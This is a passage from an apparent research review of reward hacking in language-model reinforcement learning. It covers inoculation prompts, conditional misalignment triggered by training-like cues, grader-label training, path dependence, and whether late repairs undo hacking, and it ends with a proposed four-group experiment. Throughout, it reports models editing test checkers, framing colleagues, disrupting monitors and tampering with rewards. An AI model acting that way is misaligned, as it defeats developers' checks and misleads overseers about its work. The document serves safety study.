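Khalifa and colleagues report the clearest drop in hacking. In their experiment, models could edit the file that checked their arithmetic, and the training prompt described this loophole and explained how to use it. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B hacked in nearly 100% of training rollouts, but they almost never hacked after the researchers removed the description.

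When Qwen2.5-7B was told that hacking was allowed, the share of puzzles it really solved fell early in training and only partly recovered, whereas with a penalty for hacking it kept improving. The drop is unsurprising, since a model that hacks nearly every puzzle gets little practice at solving them.

Wong and colleagues got much less reliable protection in the LeetCode environment. Some runs ended with little hacking, but in others the model learned the hack almost completely. The most protective instruction told the model to pass the tests and explained the loophole, but it also reduced coding performance the most.

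### Why the results disagree

The studies' different aims explain some of the apparent conflict. Wong and colleagues' failures don't contradict Anthropic's success, because a model can keep cheating on code without framing its colleagues. But the difference in aims can't explain why two studies of hacking disagree with each other, or why two studies of its spread do.

For hacking, the length of training may explain why the results differ. Wichers and colleagues saw signs that protection weakens with more steps, perhaps because training overrides the model's original understanding of the instruction. But the protection held when Khalifa and colleagues went through their puzzles five times, which takes several hundred steps. Wong and colleagues' runs lasted only 200 steps.

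I think a better explanation is how strongly the instruction produces hacking. If a model hacks almost every time from the start, it has little left to learn about hacking from reinforcement learning. If the instruction only slightly raises a tiny hack rate, training still has to make a rare behaviour common, and some of that learning may carry over to ordinary prompts. Whether it does could depend on luck in the early steps, which would fit the wide variation between runs. Someone could test this by training in the same environment with a weak and a strong instruction, several times each.

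Jose and Stastny have the stronger design for studying the spread of misbehaviour, because they compared five inoculated runs with five ordinary ones in the same environment. Golechha and colleagues tried six variants of the prompt once each, ranging from a request to hack to a warning that hacking is misaligned. All six models learned to hack, fastest when the prompt encouraged hacking and slowest when it forbade it. Misalignment on the monitor-disruption and frame-colleague tests was highest under inoculation prompts.

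One run per prompt is too few to conclude much from these tests. In the same team's document-trained setting, two runs of Olmo 7B that differed only in their random seed framed the colleague 65% and 39% of the time, so a gap of that size between two prompts could easily be luck. There was also little misalignment to prevent, because prompted Olmo 7B models averaged only about 4% across the six tests.

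The UK team's penalty for drifting from the reference copy may also have affected the results. Under this penalty, Olmo 7B often hacked without mentioning it in its reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that written reasoning can strengthen inoculation, because the model writes out that the user wants the behaviour. A model that leaves the hack out of its reasoning would miss this effect. Repeating the six variants without the penalty, with several runs each, would show whether the penalty matters.

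Dubiński and colleagues point out that Anthropic's models wrote out their reasoning and learned from their own answers, not another model's. Learning from their own answers can't explain why inoculation worked better for Anthropic than for the UK team and Wong and colleagues, whose models also learned that way through reinforcement learning. Wong and colleagues' model trained without written reasoning, which could explain its weaker result, but they also measured a different outcome. On the current evidence, I expect inoculation to reduce the spread in large models more often than not, but I wouldn't rely on it to remove the hack.

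### When the habit returns

If training ties a habit to an instruction, something that resembles the instruction may bring the habit back. Dubiński and colleagues call the result conditional misalignment, in which the model passes ordinary tests but misbehaves broadly when a prompt contains cues from its training.

In one example, they trained GPT-4.1 on data that included 90 answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography, under the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without the instruction, most of these inoculated models never or almost never gave their name as Hitler, while models trained without inoculation did so in 31% of answers. When tested with the instruction, the inoculated models gave the name nearly every time. The prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the persona back in a substantial share of answers, although it means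 the opposite.

Two features of reinforcement learning should make this less severe. The researchers imitated each of them with supervised training on false answers to trivia questions:

- When GPT-4.1 learned from its own answers, it was misaligned in 11.6% of responses under the original instruction, compared with 21.6% when it learned from another model's. Similar-looking prompts no longer triggered any misalignment.
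- When DeepSeek-V3.1 learned from another model's answers, misalignment under the original instruction was 18.4%. In a version whose training data included written reasoning, it was 3.1%.

Neither change removed the problem, and nobody has tested for it thoroughly after full reinforcement learning. False trivia answers also differ from hacked code. Dubiński and colleagues suspect that inoculation works better for behaviour that the model associates less strongly with evil, so it would work better for reward hacking than for a Hitler persona. They infer this from a few dissimilar datasets, so it is still a guess.

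For a coding model, the likely triggers are everyday requests. A user who writes "just make the tests pass" comes close to repeating an inoculation prompt, so developers who use the method should test the finished model on requests like this as well as on neutral ones.

### Does it teach the model to obey bad requests?

A more basic objection is that inoculation accepts the hacking and may teach the model that permission justifies bad behaviour. Wichers and colleagues tested this by explicitly asking trained models for the unwanted behaviour. Inoculation made two of the six models more likely to comply. One of them, Qwen 2.5 base, also became more likely to follow harmful requests unrelated to code, while Qwen 2 base and Mixtral became slightly less likely to.

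Wichers and colleagues reply that developers can add training examples in which the model refuses harmful requests. This seems reasonable, since developers would want such examples anyway, but the researchers didn't test them alongside inoculation. These examples also address misuse better than they address hacking, because a coding model that hacks only when its user explicitly agrees is much less of a problem than one that hacks in secret.

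Allowing the hack also wastes training time on cheating. In supervised training, adding the instruction to clean data didn't significantly reduce performance on the main tasks, so a developer could add it to all the data without knowing which examples were bad. In reinforcement learning, however, permission can lead the model to hack a task it would otherwise have learned to solve.

### Sampling under one prompt and training under another

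A method similar to inoculation tries to avoid giving the model extra encouragement to hack. The model writes its answers under one prompt, and the update then treats them as answers to another. Wichers and colleagues outline a version for reinforcement learning in which the model answers the ordinary prompt, and the training program adds the permission to hack only when it calculates the update. Any hack that still occurs is then rewarded in a context where hacking was allowed.

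Dubiński and colleagues describe a method that goes further, called recontextualization. The model first answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, then trains on those answers as if the prompt had permitted it. Most of the answers should be honest, so the model also learns to behave well when misbehaviour is allowed. Tan and colleagues cite evidence that this can reduce reward hacking in reinforcement learning.

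Changing the prompt before training risks a mismatch between the answers and the prompt under which the model learns from them. An honest answer may be unlikely under a prompt that encourages cheating, and a hack may be much more likely under that prompt than under the one that produced it. Dubiński and colleagues found more conditional misalignment when the training answers were less typical of the model. They also report that when Anthropic added permission to hack to finished episodes and trained on them by imitation, misalignment remained, especially on tests where the model acts on its own. Although that method isn't quite the same, the result is a reason to test changed prompts carefully before using them in a large run.

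### Describing the grader

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) proposes telling the model how good its grader is. Each training prompt includes a label describing the grader's weaknesses. When the model is deployed, the label describes a strict grader, even if no such grader existed during training. The method aims to teach the model how its behaviour should change as grading improves, whereas inoculation is meant to keep bad behaviour out of normal use.

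In their reinforcement learning experiment, Qwen2.5-7B judged whether a user's answer to a simple addition problem was correct. The model always earned 1 point for rejecting a wrong answer, but it earned between 0.5 and 1.5 points for agreeing with one, depending on the grader's suggestibility as stated in the label. When tested with a label of 0% suggestibility, which it had never seen, the model agreed with 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without labels and 47.6% for one trained with shuffled labels. However, three of the nine runs didn't learn to use the labels properly.

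In a second experiment, they trained Llama-3.1-8B on politically slanted articles labeled with their slant. When asked for unbiased writing, the model was even-handed 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% when trained without the labels. The original model, which had no slanted training, scored 82.0%, so the labels prevented only part of the decline.

Harris and colleagues haven't tried the method on code. A coding version could label tasks by whether the model can overwrite their tests, but developers would need to know which tests are protected. I also worry that it would directly train the model to work out what its grader rewards. That is close to the reward-seeking that Højmark and colleagues measured in o3, and a model trained this way might behave well only while it believes a strict grader is scoring it.

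### Adding the instruction before or during a run

Inoculation prompts are normally present from the first step of training. Jose and Stastny tried to inoculate Llama earlier, by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model came to describe hacking favourably, even when someone argued against it. But after it learned to hack, it was more misaligned than models that learned to hack without seeing the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 compared with their 0.25 to 0.36.

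The researchers think the documents changed what the model said about hacking without breaking the link between hacking and misalignment that it had learned in pretraining. The documents may even have strengthened that link. An inoculation prompt during reinforcement learning still helped these models, although one version of the prompt was unreliable.

None of these studies added the instruction partway through a run, after hacking had started. Khalifa and colleagues came closest, by training models to imitate about 190 hacked solutions, with no permission in the prompt, before reinforcement learning. Inoculation still worked, but the models almost never hacked when reinforcement learning began, so the experiment doesn't show whether inoculation works once a model hacks regularly.

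Telling the model that hacking is allowed could prevent only the spread that hasn't happened yet, so waiting until hacking dominates would leave little to prevent. In Jose and Stastny's runs, misalignment rose alongside the hack rate, and in the document-trained models it stopped rising once nearly every rollout was a hack.

It is harder to say how much of the spread the developer would prevent by adding the instruction sooner. Suppose hacking grows steadily, as in the earlier illustration, and the developer adds the instruction when 10% of rollouts are hacks. By then, the run has produced only about 15% of the hacks it would produce before the rate reached 50%. If the spread depends on the number of rewarded hacks, most of it is still preventable. But if it follows the change in the model's tendency to hack, most of it has already happened, because the model has covered 69% of the distance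 from its starting rate to 50% on the log-odds scale.

A late instruction also wouldn't remove what the model had learned under the ordinary prompt. It would probably raise the hack rate immediately. At a rate of 99%, about 85% of groups of 16 would contain only hacks and so provide no training signal. The old habit could stay almost unchanged while the run continued.

Returning to a checkpoint from before the hack spread and adding the instruction there would make more sense. The developer would then have to sample the model regularly without the instruction, because the hack rate in training would no longer show whether the model was also starting to hack in ordinary use.

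## Does it matter when the hack is caught, or only what the final reward is?

Rolling back a run throws away training, so it is worth doing only if hacking leaves something in the model that further training on a repaired reward wouldn't remove. That depends on how path-dependent training is. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on other traits or other kinds of training, because few researchers have let a model learn to hack through reinforcement learning, corrected it and then measured what was left.

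### High and low path dependence

AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described two views of training in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), a talk about whether a model might behave well in training only so that it can pursue other aims later. In the first view, training has high path dependence, meaning that different runs can end in very different models, depending on what each model learned along the way. In the second, it has low path dependence, meaning that similar training processes arrive at essentially the same simple solution, whatever happened early on.

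Hubinger found evidence both that the path training takes affects the final model and that it doesn't. Copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned on the same data, sometimes behaved very differently on new tasks, and reinforcement learning runs with identical settings can succeed or fail. But some small networks trained on arithmetic perform poorly for a long time and then settle on the exact algorithm, as if nothing in the early period mattered. He leaned slightly towards the second view, low path dependence, and described the two views as ends of a continuum.

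If path dependence is low, a correct reward will eventually remove the effects of earlier hacking. If it is high, later training may only hide the goals or habits that hacking left behind, so the model behaves well on the repaired tasks but still misbehaves elsewhere.

*Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (Hebbar and Hubinger, 2022) breaks path dependence into separate questions, including whether models fall into distinct clusters early in training and stay there. If they do, a temporary push either fades almost completely or moves the model into another cluster for good. A short period of hacking might then do no lasting harm while a slightly longer one did a lot, and developers would need to know where the threshold was.

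A commenter on the post suggested that path dependence varies between training processes, and the LeetCode experiments fit this. Hacking took over every unmonitored run on the standard puzzles, but with imperfect monitors, whether it took over could depend on luck early in training. Neither result shows whether the effects of hacking persist after the loophole is closed, because it stayed open throughout.

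### What a repaired reward can remove

Redwood Research has proposed a behavioural selection model that helps explain when a later reward should undo earlier learning. It predicts a model's motivations from two things: how likely each motivation was to begin with, and how strongly training selects for the behaviour it produces. For two competing motivations, this works much like Bayesian updating:

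odds after training = odds before training × relative strength of selection

Suppose a model can approach a coding puzzle by trying to solve it or by trying to satisfy the grader. For example, hacking might raise the odds of the grader-focused approach from 1:99 to 1:1 before the developer repairs the tests. If the repaired reward then lowers those odds by 5% at every step, they return to about 1:100 after 90 steps. But if both approaches produce correct code after the repair, they earn the same reward, and the odds stay at 1:1 however long the run continues.

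Training can therefore reward every program correctly and still not remove a bad motive. Wider misbehaviour, such as framing a colleague, is even harder to remove because training on coding puzzles can change it only indirectly.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) give the clearest demonstration that goals can survive a change of reward. They trained small neural networks to reach an object with a particular colour and shape in a maze. Twelve agents learned one goal each. Another 96 learned one goal and then a second, with 3 million training steps per goal. The researchers then placed every agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first.

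After training on a second goal, the agents still valued features of the first, even features the second goal didn't share, so the final reward wasn't the only influence on their preferences. When the two goals shared a feature, the agents valued that feature more strongly and learned less about the new one. Swapping the order of the goals could significantly change what an agent preferred at the end of training.

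These agents are far simpler than language models. The second stage of these runs also did nothing to discourage the old preference, because the mazes contained only the new goal and an agent that still preferred red crosses lost no reward. A repaired coding environment likewise does nothing to discourage a habit that its puzzles never bring out.

The balance of motives when the repair arrives may also affect what happens next. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which reinforcement learning favours what the model already does often. The simplest mathematical version of such training shows why. The push on each approach is

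push = how often the model uses it × (its reward − average reward)

Suppose a model in a repaired environment takes the grader-focused approach in 30% of rollouts and the task-focused approach in 3%. Both always succeed and earn 1, and everything else fails and earns 0. The average reward is 0.33, so the push toward each approach (its frequency times its reward above the average) is about 0.20 for the grader-focused one and 0.02 for the task-focused one. Although the rewards are equal, training strengthens the more common approach ten times as much. A repair made before hacking spread would probably have favoured the task-focused approach instead.

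*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* points out that a reward can only score the behaviours and motivations that a model tries. After a late repair, few of those may be honest attempts.

On the other hand, the mathematical model in *Physics of RL* suggests that diverse enough later training can outweigh the starting point. The boundary between runs that end in reward-seeking and runs that don't is roughly a straight line when the starting probability and the diversity of training are both plotted on logarithmic scales. This is a form of low path dependence, but it isn't reassuring, because even an AI model that had never hacked could end up seeking reward.

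### Signs that earlier training leaves a mark

Order always has some effect on the weights. Suppose a model takes one small training step on data A and one on data B. Compared with taking them in the opposite order, the final weights differ by approximately

η² (H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

where η is the step size, g is the slope of the error on each dataset, and H describes how that slope changes as the weights move. *Commutator Memory* (2026) traces this kind of difference to particular words that the model becomes more or less likely to produce. With the same data and the same amount of training, reversing the order reverses the sign of the effect. Because it depends on the square of the step size, the effect of one pair of updates is small, and the existence of a trace doesn't mean that anyone would notice it in the model's behaviour.

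In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), experimenters split a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model into two branches, training one on ordinary web text and the other on safety data for the last 500 million tokens of pretraining. Both branches then learned from the same example answers. Checkpoints that matched on instruction-following, refusals and capability still behaved differently after the same further training. Similarly, two models that pass the same tests after a repair might respond differently to the rest of a run if only one of them had hacked.

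Dubiński and colleagues found that corrective training can hide a problem from ordinary tests. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. Afterwards, almost none of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned. When prompted to format its answers as Python strings, which resembled the insecure code it was trained on, it gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, about ten times as often as without the prompt.

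The remaining 0.41% rate of misaligned answers is small. Under the same Python prompt, GPT-4o models trained on a mix with 90% insecure code gave misaligned answers 25% of the time, so the corrective examples seem to have removed nearly all of the effect. But even 0.41% could matter in a model that writes code millions of times a day.

Dubiński and colleagues also say that Anthropic's 2025 study found context-dependent misalignment in a model that had hacked during reinforcement learning and was then trained on human feedback. This is the most direct evidence that hacking can outlast a later correction. But training on human feedback differs from continuing the same coding run with repaired tests, so the study doesn't test patching.

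A model that has learned to look for loopholes may also be better at finding the next one. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on written regulations, where models kept adapting after each exploit was closed and learned to word their exploits to sound compliant. If coding runs behave similarly, developers who patch one loophole after another may never arrive at a correct final reward, though the case for late correction assumes they will.

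The best-known study of early and late gaming is *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024) by Denison and colleagues. It concerns reward tampering, in which a model interferes with how its reward is calculated. Summaries of the study usually report that training away milder gaming reduced later tampering but did not eliminate it. This partial reduction is compatible with either view, because we don't know how much more tampering longer training would have removed.

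In ordinary fine-tuning, developers may have time to act before misalignment spreads. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that models master the narrow task before they become broadly misaligned, and that stopping early usually avoids the misalignment while keeping over 90% of the task performance. Reinforcement learning may allow less time. According to Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, the models in Anthropic's 2025 study began to misbehave in other ways at about the same point in training as they learned to hack. If that is typical, the other misbehaviour will already have started by the time a hack is common, and the benefit of acting quickly is to limit how far it goes.

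### How quickly later training can undo the damage

The strongest evidence that late correction works comes from OpenAI. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned from training on 6,000 examples of insecure code, then trained it on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, which was a single ambiguous case. Training on correct health advice instead worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% misaligned, even though the advice was unrelated to code.

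The recovery was less complete on a broader set of tests, where every kind of misbehaviour declined but some hadn't returned to their original levels after 180 steps. The model trained on health advice also still wrote insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code. Corrective training on another subject can apparently suppress the misbehaviour that spread beyond coding while leaving more of the original coding habit, so a developer repairing a coding run should include honest coding tasks.

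Wang and colleagues limit their claim to this type of emergent misalignment. They also advise developers to prioritize checking the data near the end of training, which makes sense if later examples have the most influence.

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar recovery in other models. Misalignment fell steeply when the models trained on harmless data, and the speed didn't depend on how long they had trained on harmful data. This is consistent with low path dependence and suggests that a late repair could work about as well as an early one. But safety training was just as easy to reverse. A model that recovers quickly may lose its good behaviour just as quickly if it later trains on harmful data, so the order of the last few training stages would matter a great deal.

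Some of these quick, apparently permanent recoveries may depend on accidental features of the training data. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to erase misalignment almost at once. When the experimenters evened out a superficial difference in the data without changing its meaning, the models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

The kind of correction also matters. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B on a mixture that included 605 demonstrations of reward hacking, which raised the model's hacking score from 20.9 to 63.5 on a scale from 0 to 100. Deleting 151 of the demonstrations made no difference, but replacing them with honest answers to the same prompts lowered the score by 21 points, about half of the increase. The result comes from imitation rather than reinforcement learning, but it is a reason to repair a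 hackable task and keep it in the run instead of removing it.

Anthropic tested late correction on a much larger model in 2026. It had Claude Sonnet 5 search for ways to fix an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet gone through most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 methods within 60 hours. The best used just over 2,000 examples and closed 65% of the gap between the checkpoint's scores and perfect scores on safety tests. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had the full alignment training, closed 72%.

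This makes a late repair look easy, but the checkpoint lacked alignment training, which is a different problem from having learned to hack. Anthropic also didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which the developer would need to know before continuing the coding run after the correction. The scores also warrant some caution, because a monitor found attempts to cheat in 2.4% of about 1,600 transcripts from Anthropic's wider study of automated alignment research.

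Two other results suggest that early states can be poor guides to the finished model. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) examines how models defer to a user's stated opinion at different stages of training. The pattern of deference could be stable between neighbouring checkpoints and still fail to predict the final model, because later training changed which questions led the model to defer. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) tests blocking the internal features that carry emergent misalignment while a model trains on harmful data. The block worked for one pass through the data, but the misalignment returned with longer training. This suggests that an early safeguard may not hold if the training pressure it opposes continues.

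### Good traits can persist too

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI showed in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* that reinforcement learning can also strengthen good behaviour. They replaced 5% of a normal training mix with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. Compared with a model that had the same amount of ordinary training, the new model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. It did statistically significantly better on 30 evaluations and significantly worse on three.

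The effect extended to coding even when the conversations were only about health. On programming tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, the score for avoiding reward hacks rose from 0.136 to 0.400. Jagadeesh and colleagues found no significant improvement when they kept the multi-domain conversations but rewarded only general helpfulness, so the improvement came from the reward rather than the subject matter.

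They then tried to undo the good behaviour by training the model to give bad medical advice. They compared it with a model that hadn't yet gone through this stage of reinforcement learning:

| Evaluation | Fall without the reinforcement learning stage | Fall after good-trait training |
|---|---|---|
| General health questions | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Professional health questions | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
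| Questions about alignment | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's behaviour rules | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The model still learned to give bad medical advice, but the damage spread much less. This is close to what a developer would want from a coding run in which some hacks go unnoticed. However, the comparison can't show that the good traits were responsible, because the second model had also been through a stage of ordinary reinforcement learning. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that a lot of such training might make alignment harder to dislodge in general.

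The test with harmful prompts has a better control, because both models had the same amount of reinforcement learning. A prompt to act as a bad medical adviser lowered the average health score by 0.25 in the ordinary model and by 0.12 in the model with good-trait training. However, resistance to a prompt is a weaker test than resistance to further training.

If reinforcement learning can make good behaviour persist through later harmful training, it might also make bad behaviour hard to train out, which strengthens the case for acting early. Jagadeesh and colleagues suggest that a few steps of learning from examples may bring out a persona only shallowly, while reinforcement learning can entrench it, and they warn against entrenching undesirable personas. That could explain why OpenAI's misaligned GPT-4o, which had only imitated insecure code, recovered so easily. A model that had earned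 reward for thousands of hacks might recover more slowly.

Good traits could also reduce the need to catch hacks early, if they kept a hack from taking hold. Khursheed and colleagues tested this with the versions of GPT-OSS 20B that they had trained to follow a constitution, or set of written rules, before rewarding hacks. Besides the rule against gaming evaluations, the constitution included two easily measured preferences, for certain cheeses and for America.

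The models still learned to hack coding tasks. Mixing questions about the constitution into about a quarter of each training step didn't reduce the hacking, even though some of those questions concerned gaming a metric. But on simple text tasks unlike the coding environments, the models with constitution training hacked about half as often as the model without it. Much like the old goals of Brown and Young's maze agents, the models' good character persisted where the new reward didn't act on it directly.

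Among other traits from the same training, the preference for certain cheeses mostly persisted, while the preference for America often weakened, even in runs that still rewarded the constitution. Path dependence may therefore vary by trait within a single run, so a repair could remove one effect of hacking and leave another.

Earlier studies that Khursheed and colleagues review had equally mixed results. The effect of training against scheming weakened only slightly under later reinforcement learning for capabilities, but some effects of alignment documents introduced midway through training disappeared. In another case, a small fraction of conflicting examples erased such effects.

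### An experiment that would separate the two views

None of these results shows whether an early repair is better than a late one. The quick recoveries come mostly from models that learned bad behaviour by imitation. The maze agents did learn by reinforcement, but they aren't language models. In the OpenAI study, the good training came before the harmful training, which is the reverse of what happens when a developer patches a hack.

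The closest design is in *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026), which compares two routes to the same final setting in direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. As in GRPO's drift penalty, β sets how closely the model stays to its starting point. One group of models trained for 200 steps at β = 0.01, and the other trained for 200 steps at 0.02 and then 200 at 0.01. Across five pairs of runs, the second group scored worse on logic, at −0.12 compared with +0.29. But the second group also trained for twice as many steps, so its lower scores could come from the extra training instead of from starting at 0.02.

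A fair test of whether it matters when a hack is caught would compare four groups of runs, each trained for the same number of updates. No published study appears to have run all four. For example, in 400-step runs, one group would train in a repaired environment from the start. In the other three, hacking might take over by step 100. The experimenters would then patch the environment for one group, roll the second back to step 20 and patch its environment, and leave the third alone.

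| Group | Updates in the final model | Low path dependence predicts | High path dependence predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched from the start | 400 repaired | Little wider misbehaviour | Little wider misbehaviour |
| Hacked, then patched | 100 hackable, 300 repaired | The same as patched from the start | More than patched from the start, perhaps in only some runs |
| Hacked, rolled back and patched | 20 hackable, 380 repaired | The same as patched from the start | Close to patched from the start, if the checkpoint is early enough |
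| Never patched | 400 hackable | The most misbehaviour | The most misbehaviour |

The most informative comparison is between the models patched at step 100 and those patched from the start. Suppose 20% of the hacking model's answers on non-coding tests are misaligned at step 100, compared with 4% of the clean model's. If the figures at step 400 are 8% and 4%, the gap has shrunk from 16 points to 4, so a quarter of the extra misalignment remains.

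A gap at a single checkpoint wouldn't prove high path dependence, because the damage might still be fading. If a 16-point gap halves every 50 steps, 8 points remain 50 steps after the patch, but only 0.25 points remain after 300 steps. The experimenters should therefore score several checkpoints and continue some runs beyond step 400. A gap that keeps shrinking supports low path dependence, while one that levels off above zero supports high path dependence. Even under low path dependence, a developer who patches shortly before the end of training could release a model before the damage has faded.

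Each run has to count as one observation. Jose and Stastny point out that pooling many test answers from a few runs can understate how much the runs differ. With five runs per group, the ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 252 ways, so the smallest possible p-value in a two-sided permutation test is 2/252, or 0.008. With three runs per group, it is 0.10, so no result could meet the usual threshold of 0.05.

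More runs would be even better if hacking only sometimes leaves lasting damage. If a third of patched runs stay misaligned, there is a 13% chance that five runs will all look aligned, but only a 2% chance with ten. The experimenters should also publish each run's score, because an average would hide a split between fully recovered and badly damaged models.

Compute isn't a serious obstacle with a small model. The last three groups can share their first 100 steps, so one set of four runs takes 1,480 steps. Deng and colleagues took 49 hours to train Qwen3-4B for 400 steps. At that rate, ten sets would take about 1,800 hours on an A100, a fifth of what they used for their study of onset. It is harder to find a model whose hacking reliably spreads. Jose and Stastny's 70-billion-parameter Llama is a better candidate than most, but it would take much more compute.

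The tests should include situations unrelated to code, with and without prompts that resemble the original training, because Dubiński and colleagues found leftover misalignment mainly with such prompts. They should also include the grader gap that Højmark and colleagues used to measure reward-seeking. The experimenters could also reopen the loophole in a copy of each finished model and count the training steps until the copy hacks. If path dependence is low, a patched model should take as long to relearn the hack as a model that never hacked takes to learn it. If the patched model is faster, that would mean the repair had only suppressed the hack, not removed it.

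The rolled-back models would show whether an early checkpoint is early enough. If they do better than the models patched without a rollback, returning to the checkpoint was worth the lost training. If they still do worse than the models patched from the start, the first 20 steps had already done some harm, and a developer would have to find the flaw before the run began to avoid it.
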